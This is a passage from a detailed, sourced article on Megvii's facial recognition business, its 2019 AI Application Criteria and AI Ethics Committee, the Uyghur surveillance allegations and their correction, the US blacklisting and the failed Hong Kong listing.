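# Megvii's AI Ethics Committee and AI Application Criteria

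## Megvii and its facial recognition business before July 2019

Megvii is a Beijing company that develops facial recognition and other image recognition software. Its best-known product is Face++, an online platform that lets outside programmers build the company's algorithms into their own apps. In July 2019 Megvii published the AI Application Criteria, six principles for the use of artificial intelligence. In August, as it applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, it announced an AI Ethics Committee. That October the United States put the company on a trade blacklist.

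Megvii's AI Ethics Committee was meant to watch a business that, by the middle of 2019, earned most of its money from cameras and software for public safety and traffic, sold largely to government bodies. Two outside investigations had also linked the company to the policing of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from the northwestern region of Xinjiang, where the Chinese government was holding very large numbers of people in camps. One of the two investigators later withdrew that claim.

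### Founders and investors

Yin Qi, Tang Wenbin and Yang Mu founded Megvii in 2011. They had met at Tsinghua University in Beijing, in a class taught by the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, and had written a social app that recognised faces. The app was an extracurricular project, but it did well enough for them to start the company, which for a time also traded as Face++. In the South China Morning Post's *Rising Chinese AI star Megvii gets caught in the US-China tech war*, Yin said that Yang did the coding while the other two stood behind him and pointed. By May 2019 Megvii had about 2,000 staff and a valuation of US$4 billion.

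Megvii's backers included the e-commerce group Alibaba, its payments affiliate Ant Financial, the manufacturer Foxconn and an investment arm of the Bank of China. Business Insider also counted China's state venture capital fund among the biggest investors. Megvii raised another US$750 million in May 2019, and KrASIA's *China's largest facial recognition developer Megvii files for HK IPO* lists a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and the Australian bank Macquarie among the investors in that round. Alibaba also owns the South China Morning Post, which disclosed the ownership in its article and published much of what Megvii's management said in public that spring.

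### Verification and identification

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image and turns it into a list of numbers, designed so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. To compare two faces, the software measures how far apart their lists are and reports a match if the distance is below a set threshold. Most of Megvii's products for consumers and banks used this method for face verification, which checks a face against the single record on file for the identity a person claims. People in China used Megvii's face verification to unlock phones, approve payments and prove their identity at banks and airports.

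Face identification takes a face with no claimed identity, often from a street camera, and searches for it among many records. False matches become more likely as the search grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. An impostor at a bank counter has one chance in a million of passing. But if police search one face against N records, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N, assuming the comparisons are independent. For a database of a million people, that is about 63 percent. A camera network that checks 100,000 passers-by against a watch list of 10,000 makes a billion comparisons and can expect around a thousand false alerts. Lowering the threshold, so that only closer pairs count as a match, reduces false alerts but misses more of the people the police are looking for.

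Facial identification raises ethical problems that better accuracy would not solve. Someone who verifies her face at a bank usually knows it is happening and wants the result. A camera that performs identification scans everyone who walks past, nearly all of them suspected of nothing, and the operator alone decides whose faces go on the list. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a study of police surveillance in Xinjiang, explains that under international human rights law, collection of personal data must be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, have a clear legal basis, and be subject to independent oversight. The group found that Chinese law met none of these requirements for the police, and the country then had no general data protection law. A supplier of identification software therefore could not count on a court or regulator to restrain its customer,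 so any refusal of a use would have to come from the supplier.

Megvii sold facial recognition for both identity checks and state surveillance. Business Insider described stations in Beijing that matched passengers' faces to their identity cards, and reported that Face++ was part of Skynet, the state's network of about 170 million security cameras. KCUR (2018), an American public radio station, reported sales to public security bureaus (China's police authorities) under the Sharp Eyes programme, which aimed to join existing cameras into one national system. When KCUR's reporter asked how the police would use the technology, Xie, answering for Megvii, conceded that much of it had serious limitations and said that the company only provided the technology and the police "do their job with it". Megvii took this position about a year before it wrote down any principles.

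### Where the revenue came from

Megvii calls its public safety and traffic business City IoT, where IoT stands for "internet of things". The draft prospectus it filed in Hong Kong in August 2019 gave the first detailed figures. According to The Irish Times' *Megvii Tech eyes Hong Kong IPO valued at $1bn* (2019), the prospectus showed that City IoT brought in 73 percent of revenue in the first half of that year. Taipei Times (2019) reported City IoT sales of 694.8 million yuan for those six months, and Caixin Global (2019) reported total revenue of 949 million yuan, which gives a share of 73.2 percent. Everything else Megvii sold, including the phone and payment software it was best known for, brought in about 254 million yuan.

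Megvii launched the City IoT unit in 2015, and the unit's share of revenue rose from about 27 percent in 2016 to three-quarters in 2018, according to AVCJ, a trade journal for private equity investors. Sales in the first half of 2019 were 270 percent higher than a year earlier. Yin spoke of benchmark projects overseas that year, but customers outside mainland China supplied only 4.9 percent of total revenue, so foreign buyers had little commercial leverage over how the company behaved.

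Besides policing, City IoT covered traffic management, resource planning, and software for schools and kindergartens, so the police share was at most 73 percent and could have been much lower.

The size of Megvii's police business is uncertain. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, wrote in August 2019 that Megvii's clients included public security bureaus in over 260 cities, where its software had led to some 10,000 arrests. AVCJ repeated both numbers but objected that the first did not match the prospectus, which gave 112 cities as of June 2019. Taipei Times adds that 112 was 38 percent of all cities in China, which implies a total of about 295, so 260 would be nearly 90 percent. The two counts may measure different things, since a police bureau could use a Megvii product without its city having bought a City IoT system. The prospectus figure is safer to use because a company is legally responsible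 for what its prospectus states.

The arrest figures call for even more caution. In May 2019 the South China Morning Post put the total at more than 5,000 fugitives arrested since 2016, half of Bloomberg's figure. The newspaper also reported a statement by CloudWalk, a rival firm, crediting its own technology with over 10,000 arrests. Such totals depend on someone's judgement that software, rather than ordinary police work, led to an arrest, and suppliers have an incentive to credit their software. The figures do show that the police used Megvii's software to find people, on a scale of thousands of arrests.

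According to the prospectus, most City IoT customers were system integrators, firms that buy components from several suppliers and install a finished system for a government or a company. AVCJ noted that Megvii recognised the integrator as its customer "instead of the relevant end-user". Megvii had told the South China Morning Post in May that it required clients not to weaponise its technology or use it to infringe human rights. If the client is an integrator, however, the police force that runs the cameras may not have agreed to those terms.

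### The April 2019 report on Uyghur recognition

In April 2019 The New York Times published an investigation by Paul Mozur into software that police use to check whether a face looks Uyghur. Unlike verification and identification, this task involves sorting faces by a supposed trait and does not require establishing who anyone is. Greater accuracy makes the software more harmful, since its purpose is to single people out by ethnicity. The Times relied on five people with direct knowledge of the systems, police databases, procurement documents and the companies' own advertising, according to The China Project's *‘Automated racism’* (2019). Almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought the technology since 2018. In Sanmenxia, a city in central China far from Xinjiang, a system had run 500,000 checks in a month on whether residents were Uyghurs. Hong Kong Free Press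 (2019) reported that experts consulted by the Times called this the first known case of a government intentionally using artificial intelligence for racial profiling.

The article named Megvii alongside SenseTime, Yitu, CloudWalk and the camera maker Hikvision. IPVM (2019), a video surveillance trade publication, later summarised the allegation as having "developed and advertised" such software. Megvii answered in May that its products "are not designed or customised to target or label ethnic groups", which is hard to reconcile with the allegation. The Times had several kinds of evidence that the police were buying and using the technology, as well as the advertising for it. The evidence against Megvii in particular was thinner. The China Project's account mentions no Megvii contract and no police force using a Megvii product for this purpose.

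SenseTime, Megvii's larger rival, sold its 51 percent stake in a "smart policing" joint venture in Xinjiang. The China Project, drawing on the Financial Times, called this the first time a major Chinese technology company had opted out of operations in the region. The venture continued under its other owner, so the sale may have changed little in practice. Still, outsiders could verify that the sale took place, and a comparable business decision at Megvii would be good evidence that its ethics committee had some effect.

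### The Human Rights Watch report and its correction

The second accusation came on 2 May 2019, in the first edition of Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The report examined the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system in Xinjiang that pools data about residents and flags people for investigation, some of whom end up in the camps. Officials use the system through a phone app. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The researchers could read the code but never saw the app in use, because they had no username or password to log in with and did not connect to the system's servers.

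They found Face++ in that code. The first edition stated that the app used a Face++ function to check whether the photograph on an identity card matched the person's face, or to compare the pictures on two documents. Police who were sorting people for detention would have been using Face++ for verification. According to a footnote, companies have to buy a licence to use Face++ in an app, which suggested a commercial relationship. Human Rights Watch also named Face++ in the heading of its recommendations to companies, alongside Hikvision, the internet company Baidu and the state contractor that built the system. The report included Megvii's 1 May statement to the group that it had no relationship with the IJOP.

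Within the month, Human Rights Watch qualified the claim in a note added to the online edition, conceding that its text "did not precisely convey our analysis at that time". It explained that Face++ is open to any developer, so someone might have left the code in the app without ever using it, and said it had reached no conclusion about Megvii's role. On 27 May Megvii wrote again, saying it had checked its access logs and found that the Face++ account in the app's code had never been active. Human Rights Watch then re-examined the software and published a full correction in early June.

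The correction withdraws the accusation. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Face++ code in the app's log-in function was inoperable, and it concluded that Face++ "seems not to have collaborated" in the version it had examined. It also removed the name from its recommendations. The finding about the logs relies on Megvii's word, but Human Rights Watch itself established that the code did not work, which is enough to refute the original claim. *China is using app to collect personal information on its citizens* (Ordonez and Jung, 2019) had repeated the accusation on ABC News, which updated the story within days. There is no good evidence that Megvii helped to build the IJOP app, and accounts that still cite the May report against the company are wrong.

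Human Rights Watch added that its recommendations still applied to any company providing public security technology in Xinjiang. The correction also did not affect the Times investigation, which concerned other software and relied on other evidence. Megvii later told investors in its prospectus, as quoted by AVCJ, that the episode had caused "significant damages to our reputation" that it could not fully repair. Business Insider reported that Face++ was used by 300,000 developers in 150 countries. The episode also showed that, with so many developers, Megvii's code could end up in a police app without anyone at the company having approved it, and Megvii had to search its own logs to find out whether anyone had used it.

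### The Entity List

While the first edition still stood, the US government was considering adding Megvii to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of organisations to which nobody may export American goods, software or technology without a licence. The seller must apply to the department for the licence and may well be refused. Listing does not fine the company, freeze its money or stop it from selling its own products. The effect on the company depends on how much American technology it needs. The government had added the telecoms company Huawei to the list the week before, and shares in American chip makers that supplied Huawei fell sharply.

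On 23 May 2019 The Japan Times (2019) carried a Bloomberg report that the government was considering five more companies: Megvii, Hikvision, Dahua, Meiya Pico and iFlytek. Unnamed officials and other sources spoke of the companies' role in the repression of Uyghurs. They also said the administration had held back earlier to protect trade talks with China, which had since stalled. Bloomberg judged that software firms such as Megvii relied less on American components than the camera makers did. Megvii did not comment at first, and later said it was "not aware of being on any U.S. government list".

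Megvii remained at risk of blacklisting after the June correction. BloombergQuint's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police* reported the retraction but still counted Megvii among the five candidates. The Commerce Department listed the company in October, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Blacklists Eight Chinese Technology Firms Over Alleged Human Rights Issues* (2019) records. Megvii published its AI Application Criteria on 8 July, between the correction and the listing, about six weeks after the first reports that it might be blacklisted.

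## The AI Application Criteria and the ethics committee, July and August 2019

Megvii published the AI Application Criteria in a press release on 8 July 2019. The six principles total a little over 200 words. Megvii (2019) said it had based them on its own management standards and hoped other AI companies would use them as a reference. Seven weeks later it filed to list in Hong Kong, and its draft prospectus also described an ethics committee, a whistle-blowing procedure and a promise that customers had to make.

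### The six principles

Megvii wrote only the first principle, integrity, in the first person. In it, the company promised to be a responsible corporate citizen, to obey applicable laws and generally accepted ethical principles, and to improve the welfare of society. It also stated "we do not weaponize our technologies", the only prohibition on a particular use in the criteria.

Megvii did not define "weaponize". The word could cover only military arms, such as a drone that picks its target by face, which would leave out a police camera network, or it could cover any use of the technology to hurt people. When Megvii repeated the promise in August, Biometric Update's *Megvii commits to guard against weaponization of facial recognition technology* used the broad sense and reported a commitment against weaponising AI "in mass surveillance". The company's wording does not go that far, and the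 narrow sense fits much better with a business that earned most of its revenue from City IoT. The promise to obey the law adds little, since Human Rights Watch had found two months earlier that Chinese law put few real limits on what the police could collect.

Under the human oversight principle, people should be able to supervise the development of AI and the decisions it makes, and to step in if necessary. Megvii did not specify which people, so a police officer who looks at each match before acting on it would satisfy the principle, even though the person being identified has no say. The principle addresses the danger of a machine acting alone, but nobody had accused Megvii of allowing that. The police in the New York Times investigation fully controlled the software and used it as they intended.

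The principle of technical robustness and security calls for AI that is accurate, efficient and resistant to attack, and for products to be "tested extensively, used carefully and monitored rigorously". Megvii set no maximum error rate and named no outside tester. The criteria also contain no rule for how an operator should weigh false alerts against missed suspects.

Under the fairness and diversity criterion, developers should minimise systematic bias from their data and algorithms, and AI products should be available to everyone regardless of age, gender or race. These requirements concern how well a product works and who may use it, so software that flags Uyghur faces could meet both. Megvii did not include a ban on classifying people by ethnicity, which would have directly answered the Times investigation.

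On accountability, Megvii wrote that AI products should be auditable and that errors, bias and other harm, "once identified", should be acknowledged and dealt with promptly. It did not say who would audit the products or whether anyone outside the company would see the results. The criteria give people whom the police stop because of a false match no way to complain.

Under the last principle, data and privacy protection, Megvii promises strict protection for the personal information of "the end users". On a phone, the end user is the person whose face the software checks. In a City IoT project, the end user is more naturally the police force or building manager running the cameras. People walking past the cameras are not users, so the wording may not cover those with the most reason to worry. There is also no mention of consent, and no limit on what data a customer may collect or how long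 it may keep it.

On the day of the release, Shang (2019) reported in *Megvii Publishes "AI Application Criteria", Becoming Industry Rule Maker* that the criteria gave standards for each principle and solutions "for every possible situation". The published principles are not that specific. Some of the detail may be in a code of ethical conduct for AI that Megvii issued internally in 2019 and required all staff to follow.

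### The Chinese text

That code appears in the Shanghai listing papers of 2021, where Megvii also set out the six principles in Chinese. They closely match the English, except that the integrity principle ends with the welfare of society and omits the sentence about weaponising. The version the Shanghai exchange received therefore ruled out no particular use. Megvii may have dropped the sentence by 2021, or may have written it only for foreign readers.

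Other differences are smaller. In English, AI "should not trample on human autonomy", which could protect an individual from being watched or sorted. The Chinese verb, 超越, means to exceed, so the sentence reads more like a warning about machines escaping human control. The Chinese privacy principle covers "users" (用户) and is no clearer than the English about whether that includes passers-by. The Chinese accountability principle goes slightly further than the English because it requires both that an AI product can be audited and that someone can be held responsible for it.

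The Shanghai papers date the criteria to 17 July 2019. Megvii's release and Shang's article are both dated 8 July, so 17 July is probably a mistake.

### Chinese principles of May and June 2019

Megvii had several recent Chinese models to draw on. On 25 May the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute, released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had led the drafting. On 31 May an industry association, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, released a draft pledge on self-discipline, translated into English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019). The most official text came on 17 June, when an expert committee set up by the Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight principles for "responsible AI". According to New America's *Translation* (2019), the committee's seven members were five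 academics and two company representatives, Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi of Megvii.

| | Megvii's criteria, 8 July | State principles, 17 June | Beijing principles, 25 May | Draft industry pledge, 31 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent and data collection | Strict protection of end users' data; no mention of consent | Right to know and right to choose; ways to withdraw authorisation | Informed consent for people the system affects; ways to withdraw data | Only lawful, legitimate and necessary collection |
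| Discrimination | Less systematic bias; access for all | No bias or discrimination at any stage, from data collection to use | Less discrimination and bias, as far as possible | No bias against specific groups; repeated testing of algorithms |
| Misuse | No weaponising by Megvii | Ban on abuse and malicious use | No use of AI against people | No harm to the public through abuse of AI |
| Responsibility | Auditable products; prompt correction of known errors | Defined duties for developers, users and beneficiaries | Traceable and auditable systems | A responsible party for each harm; ethical reviews |

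Yin therefore sat on the committee behind a text that gave people a right to know, a right to choose and a way to withdraw their data. Three weeks later, his own company published principles that included none of these. Megvii cannot have left them out through ignorance. More likely, it left them out because a camera supplier that promised passers-by a choice would have had to change what it sold, whereas the state principles were addressed to everyone involved in AI and committed no particular company.

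Stronger wording might not have restrained the police. In *Lofty Principles, Conflicting Interests*, a study for the Berlin think tank MERICS, Arcesati (2021) cautions that in the state principles "human rights" does not imply liberal democratic values and "societal security" means stability as the Communist Party defines it. She adds that China's emerging data rules restricted companies but left the government almost free to use citizens' data for policing.

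Such vagueness was also common in the industry. The internet companies Baidu and Tencent had published principles in 2018, and Arcesati finds similar ideas in all three companies' texts, with Tencent's the most detailed. Most Chinese companies had no procedure for carrying out such principles, so Megvii stood out by announcing a body to do so.

### The committee in the Hong Kong prospectus

Megvii described the AI Ethics Committee in the draft prospectus it filed on 25 August, which had a separate section on AI ethics. In a letter to investors, Yin called the section's contents "real policies, not mere words", but conceded that it was still early. Quartz reported that the committee had external members and would review ethical issues in the company and the wider AI industry.

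Accounts differ slightly on whom the committee advised. Dai reports in *China facial recognition unicorn Megvii pledges to guard against weaponisation of AI* that the company would brief the board on the committee's decisions and recommendations. Biometric Update, summarising the same newspaper's coverage, wrote that the recommendations would go to management. Arcesati, who cites the prospectus directly, describes recommendations to the board, based on internal investigations and reports from whistle-blowers. These accounts are consistent if the committee advised management and the board heard about it afterwards. No account mentions a power to block a sale, cancel a contract or publish a finding.

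The committee's influence therefore depended on the people it advised. Caixin's *Risks Mount for Chinese AI Firm as It Heads for IPO* (2019) reported that the three founders owned 16.8 percent of Megvii but held most of the votes through shares with extra voting rights, and that they expected to keep that control after listing. If management rejected a recommendation and the founders agreed, outside shareholders could not outvote the founders.

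The whistle-blowing procedure let employees bring information to the committee without going through management. Dai reported that they could "raise concerns confidentially" with it about possible improprieties, irresponsible acts or violations. An engineer asked to build an ethnicity classifier, for example, could have reported the request. The procedure was less suited to discovering misuse after a sale, because most City IoT sales went through integrators and Megvii's staff might never learn how the final customer used the cameras. As the press described it, the procedure gave members of the public no equivalent way to raise concerns.

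Press reports also give a different number of principles from the July release, which listed six. Dai counted eight core principles in the prospectus, as did finews.asia's *Chinese AI Firm Assures Ethics With Standalone Section in IPO Prospectus*. The simplest explanation is that both split two of the three principles with double names, "technical robustness and security" and "fairness and diversity", but left "data and privacy protection" whole. Dai's list does give diversity as a separate item. A line that finews.asia quotes about testing AI extensively and monitoring it rigorously matches the July text word for word, which suggests that Megvii carried the criteria over unchanged. Megvii's later web page, *Leader and Practitioner in AI*, still listed six areas. A mix-up with the eight state principles is also possible, but there is no sign that Megvii added two principles in August and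 then dropped them.

### The customer covenant

The prospectus also said that customers had to promise in their contracts not to use Megvii's technology for "any illegal or inappropriate purposes, including infringement of human rights". Quartz reported that the terms of use for Face++ contained the same promise, so it applied to outside programmers as well as large buyers. This requirement went further than the criteria, which do not mention human rights and bind only Megvii. Megvii had already described such a requirement in May, so it did not originate with the committee.

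Quartz also wrote that Megvii's products were "structured to guard against weaponization and misuse". In the fuller quotation that finews.asia gives, the subject is "our contracts". The difference matters because a product can be designed to prevent a customer from sorting faces by ethnicity, while a contract can only forbid it, leaving the supplier to detect violations and respond.

A covenant of this kind is a promise to Megvii, so someone whom the police track with its software would normally have no claim under it. Enforcement would depend on Megvii acting against its own customer, which in City IoT was usually an integrator.

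The Shanghai listing papers give an example of how this worked for a private buyer. After news reports about facial recognition in property sales offices, where one visitor reportedly wore a helmet to avoid the cameras, Megvii explained that the technology company involved, Mingyuan, had obtained Megvii cameras through a third party. Megvii's contract required that third party and its customers to use the products lawfully, including by getting express consent from the people whose data they collected. Megvii argued that it had only made the hardware and had given proper notice of the legal duties, and that Mingyuan and the other companies running the system were responsible for their own conduct. The contract clause had not prevented the filming, and Megvii used it mainly to place the blame on others.

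Megvii warned investors in its prospectus that it could not assure them its measures against misuse "will always be effective", according to Caixin. Companies routinely include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence that Megvii doubted the covenant.

### Who sat on the committee

The trade publication IPVM reported in *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) that the prospectus listed Emmanuel Lagarrigue, chief innovation officer of the French electrical equipment company Schneider Electric, as a member of the AI Ethics Committee. He is the only member whom outside accounts identify from the prospectus. Lagarrigue told IPVM that he had no relationship with Megvii and "was never part of it". He wrote that the company had approached him in mid-2019 and that he declined later that year, "before that committee was ever assembled".

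The prospectus was wrong to present Lagarrigue as a member, whether he declined before or after 25 August. Either Megvii listed a man who had already refused, or it listed him while he was still considering the invitation and had not yet assembled the committee it had told investors about. His phrase "later in the year" fits an autumn refusal slightly better, and Megvii may have mistaken early interest for agreement.

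He gave this account more than a year after the events, when the United States had blacklisted Megvii and any executive would have wanted distance from the company. Because he never joined the committee, he may not have known exactly when the others first met. But he had no obvious reason to invent the refusal, and Megvii does not appear to have contradicted him. In its statement to IPVM for the same article, Megvii denied that its products target ethnic groups and did not mention the committee's membership.

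Quartz mentioned external members without naming any, and Arcesati refers only to "one listed international member", evidently Lagarrigue. The names matter because the committee's independence depended on its external members. An executive at a large European company could have resigned publicly if Megvii ignored him, without much harm to his career. Without him, it is unclear whether the committee had any member who could have done the same.

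### When the committee began

Megvii has given two dates for the committee's foundation, July and August 2019. Xinmin Weekly (2020), a Shanghai magazine, reported that Yin told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that in July 2019 Megvii had become the first AI company in China to set up an "AI governance committee". In its Shanghai listing papers, Megvii dated the AI Ethics Committee to August and described it as a body directly under the board.

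August is the better date. Yin was speaking a year later and used a different name, and he may have confused the committee with the criteria, which came out in July. The 8 July release does not mention a committee, though Megvii would have had good reason to advertise one when announcing its ethical principles. Megvii could still have formed it later that month, but a formal answer to a stock exchange deserves more weight than a conference speech. A company text from January 2020, carried by the Hong Kong financial news site Finet (2020), dates the criteria to July but the committee only to "the same year".

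It is less certain that the committee was working by August. Two days after the filing, Elegant (2019) wrote in *Chinese A.I. Startup Megvii Files for an IPO in Hong Kong* that Megvii "is setting up" an ethics committee, and Lagarrigue's account is also consistent with a committee that formally existed before it had members. By 24 December Megvii was presenting the committee as established. A company release (Megvii, 2019) reported that its president, Fu Yingbo, had described the principles and the system for carrying them out, including the committee, at a business summit in Chengdu. Most likely, Megvii sought members from the middle of the year, announced the committee in August and assembled it some time after that. The list of milestones on the company's web page includes the principles under July 2019 but has no entry for the committee.

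Yin's claim to have been first in China is plausible but hard to test, since it depends on what counts as an ethics committee. Arcesati more cautiously calls Megvii one of the few companies to create internal structures of this kind. She also cites a Beijing News article of 26 July 2019 on how an AI company should form an ethics committee, and notes that Guo Rui, a Renmin University scholar who advised the government, had urged companies to set up such committees. Yin gave a commercial reason for taking governance seriously. He told the conference that AI kept running into ethical and legal problems, and that a company that failed to clear these "time bombs" in time might not survive.

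## Sanctions and outside reports, September 2019 to December 2020

Megvii's new commitments met their first public controversy in China, about a week after the company filed its prospectus. It concerned students.

### Monitoring students in class

In early September 2019, a picture of Megvii software analysing teenage students in a classroom spread across the Chinese internet. According to *AI Startup Megvii Gets Knuckles Rapped over Class Monitoring Demo* (Zhao, 2019), the product could count how often a student raised a hand and use face and body movements to estimate how often the student paid attention to the teacher. Attention is harder to measure than hand-raising, because a camera records only what a student's face and body are doing, and a student who looks out of the window may still be listening.

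Critics objected more to the monitoring itself than to its accuracy. They wrote that Megvii was endangering students' privacy and their freedom to explore campus life in their own way. Megvii replied on Weibo on 2 September, calling the picture a product demonstration and saying that its education products were for campus safety. It turned off comments on the post. Campus safety does not explain why the software should measure attention. *School software sparks privacy worries* (Cao, Zhao and Xu, 2019) cites an industry insider who said that one school had wanted security and protection from bullying, but that technology companies were rushing to add functions that analysed how students behaved in class.

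Megvii's facial recognition technology was also used in real classrooms. *Chinese Ministry Recommends Caution After Facial Recognition Enters Classrooms* (Xu, 2019) reported that China Pharmaceutical University in Nanjing had installed Megvii cameras at its gates, in its library and in two classrooms. A university official said they helped teachers notice students who were playing with their phones or reading something else. The university had consulted legal and public security authorities and concluded that the cameras did not violate privacy, because a classroom is a public place. It is unclear whether the viral picture came from Nanjing. Global Times' *Top education authority pledges to limit use of facial recognition systems* (2019) described it as showing a college testing the system, while Megvii maintained that it was only advertising.

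The education ministry responded within the week. On 5 September Lei Chaozi, who headed its science and technology department, said that schools should collect personal information only when necessary, and then as little as possible. The same day, the ministry and other departments issued guidelines requiring guardians' consent for the collection of children's data. The BBC's *China to curb facial recognition and apps in schools* reports that schools were also to seek the views of parents, students and teachers before introducing such technology. The consent rule would have protected few of the university students in Nanjing, since most were presumably adults.

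An ethics committee could have asked Megvii, before any sale, whether a school needs to measure attention and who should agree to it. No press report on the dispute mentions the AI Ethics Committee. If Lagarrigue's account is right, the committee may not have had any members yet. In a separate statement that Xu reported, Megvii said it was open to recommendations from the public, but it did not announce any change to the product.

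### The Entity List decision

On 7 October 2019 the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding Megvii and 27 other Chinese organisations to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), took effect two days later. Twenty of the organisations were police bodies in Xinjiang, including the regional public security bureau and a police college, and the other eight were companies. The rule describes the police bodies as "engaging in" activities contrary to American foreign policy interests and the companies as "enabling" those activities. It describes all 28 as "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

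To list an organisation, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it is involved in such activities or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. In the rule, officials state that Megvii met this standard but give no facts about the company to support this. Megvii's entry consists of its name, two versions of a Beijing address and the licence terms. The entries for Hikvision, Dahua, Meiya Pico and Yixin include addresses in Xinjiang, but those for Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu and iFlytek do not. The government may have had good evidence against Megvii, but it did not publish any, so the listing adds little to what outsiders knew about the company's conduct.

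Megvii also had no formal chance to respond beforehand, because the rule was exempt from the usual notice and public comment. An interagency committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds organisations to the list by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. Licence applications for most goods faced a presumption of denial. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that this appeared to be the first use of the list against companies accused of human rights violations that did not otherwise involve goods under American export control.

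Megvii immediately called the listing groundless and attributed it to "a misunderstanding of our company and our technology", according to *3 of China's Leading A.I. Firms Land on U.S.'s Latest Blacklist* (Elegant, 2019). Megvii said that projects in Xinjiang had supplied around 1 percent of its revenue in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019. It also pointed out that Human Rights Watch had corrected its report (Fortune, 2019). The correction cleared Megvii of helping to build the police app, but neither the app nor the report appears in the rule.

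The revenue figures are more useful, but they address only part of the accusation. They confirm that Megvii had projects in Xinjiang in 2018, when the authorities there were detaining people on a very large scale, but don't show what those projects did. The figures are also broken down by region, and the New York Times had found police forces across much of China seeking technology to recognize Uyghurs, so a supplier could have sold it widely without earning anything in Xinjiang.

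Megvii did not describe the fall in its Xinjiang revenue to zero as a withdrawal, and the projects may simply have ended. Leaving Xinjiang for ethical reasons would have been a business decision comparable to SenseTime's sale of its stake there. The committee cannot have caused the fall, because the half-year with no Xinjiang revenue ended on 30 June, before Megvii had published its criteria or announced the committee.

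Megvii said that it required clients not to weaponise its technology or use it illegally, one of its ethical commitments. The statement is recorded by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which collects allegations against companies and their replies. Oman Observer's *US widens blacklist to include China's top AI startups* (2019) reported similar assurances from two other listed companies: SenseTime was developing a code of ethics, and Hikvision had hired a former American ambassador to advise it on human rights. These measures did not keep any of the three companies off the list, and the rule does not mention them. In the published accounts of its reply, Megvii did not offer a review by the AI Ethics Committee, although an independent review of the Xinjiang projects would have been better evidence than the company's own assurance.

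Megvii initially said that the effect on its business would be minimal, but a week after the announcement, Yin Qi told staff in an internal letter that the company could no longer directly buy American servers or graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run image recognition software. Yin called Megvii "well-equipped for the fight" and blamed Chinese companies for neglecting basic research. Feng and Dai obtained the letter and reported on it in *Megvii CEO says US ban will hit its supply of servers*.

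Megvii's revenue grew 2.7 percent in the second half of 2019, after more than tripling in the first, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megvii fell nearly 28 per cent short on sales targets* (Schwartz, 2020). The listing probably does not account for the whole slowdown, because it took effect in the middle of that half-year and did not stop anyone from buying Megvii's products.

### The failed Hong Kong listing

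The blacklisting also threatened the share sale for which Megvii had written its ethics section. Oman Observer's *Goldman evaluating role in China's Megvii IPO after US blacklist* (2019) reported that Goldman Sachs, one of three banks sponsoring the sale, was reviewing its involvement. Megvii had hoped to list by the end of November. American investors could still legally buy the shares, because the Entity List restricts exports to a company, not investment in it. An order from the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2021) later banned trading in certain securities connected with Megvii.

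Megvii met the Hong Kong exchange's listing committee on 21 November. According to Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Giant Megvii Faces HKEx Queries on IPO Application* (2019), which carried a Bloomberg report, the exchange then asked further questions, some prompted by public complaints. An online campaign had urged people to write to the exchange, and a circulating letter argued that Megvii had broken the listing rules by disclosing too little about the risk of sanctions. South China Morning Post's *China AI start-up Megvii pushes ahead with IPO despite US blacklisting* described about 40 pages of risk factors in the draft prospectus, including a warning that prolonged trade restrictions might seriously harm the business. By November the restrictions had taken effect, and this general warning, written in August, no longer informed investors adequately about them.

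Accounts conflict on whether the exchange then approved the listing. Reuters reported on 6 January 2020, citing unnamed sources, that it had, according to *Blacklisted Chinese AI Startup Megvii Back on Track for HK IPO* (Jia, 2020). GlobalCapital's *US blacklisted-Megvii wins approval for Hong Kong IPO* also reported the approval, citing two sources close to the deal. But more than a year later, Fortune (2021) wrote that Megvii had submitted a 600-page document to show how small its business in Xinjiang was, and that the listing committee "remained unconvinced".

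The January reports are the better evidence that the listing was approved, because they were written at the time and give specific next steps. The National, using Reuters' account, wrote that all three banks, including Goldman, were working on updated listing papers and that Megvii would wait until after the Chinese New Year. Fortune may have treated the committee's doubts in November and the listing's final failure as one event. Still, neither Megvii nor the exchange confirmed the approval, and the sale never took place.

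The application expired on 25 February 2020, six months after Megvii had filed it. Exchange rules allowed a three-month extension, but Megvii planned to file again with its 2019 accounts, according to TechNode (2020). The Standard's *Megvii Technology to resurrect US1b IPO* partly blamed the coronavirus epidemic, which had brought much business in China to a halt. The reporter Tudor-Ackroyd gave more weight to the blacklisting, which was likely to deter banks and foreign investors. Megvii denied that it had given up on Hong Kong, but it did not refile there, and by January 2021 it had turned to Shanghai.

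In press accounts, the exchange's questions were about sanctions, and nothing in those accounts suggests that it asked whether the AI Ethics Committee had met or what it had decided. Outsiders also lost a way to find out when the listing failed, because a listed company has to publish annual reports. Shareholders could have checked these for the committee's members and work, or asked why they were missing.

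### The AI governance institute

Two days after the reported approval, on 8 January 2020, Megvii announced an AI governance institute (AI治理研究院). According to the announcement, carried by Finet, the institute would work with outside experts to study problems common to AI governance worldwide, and would discuss them with the public. It was a research body with no role in reviewing the company's own products or sales.

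The same text describes the AI Ethics Committee, in a single clause, as a body for discussing AI with all parts of society and promoting the healthy development of AI. In the prospectus, the committee received whistle-blowers' reports and had an advisory role, but by January Megvii was presenting it to a general audience as a forum for discussion.

The institute's first publication reviewed ten controversies in AI governance from around the world:

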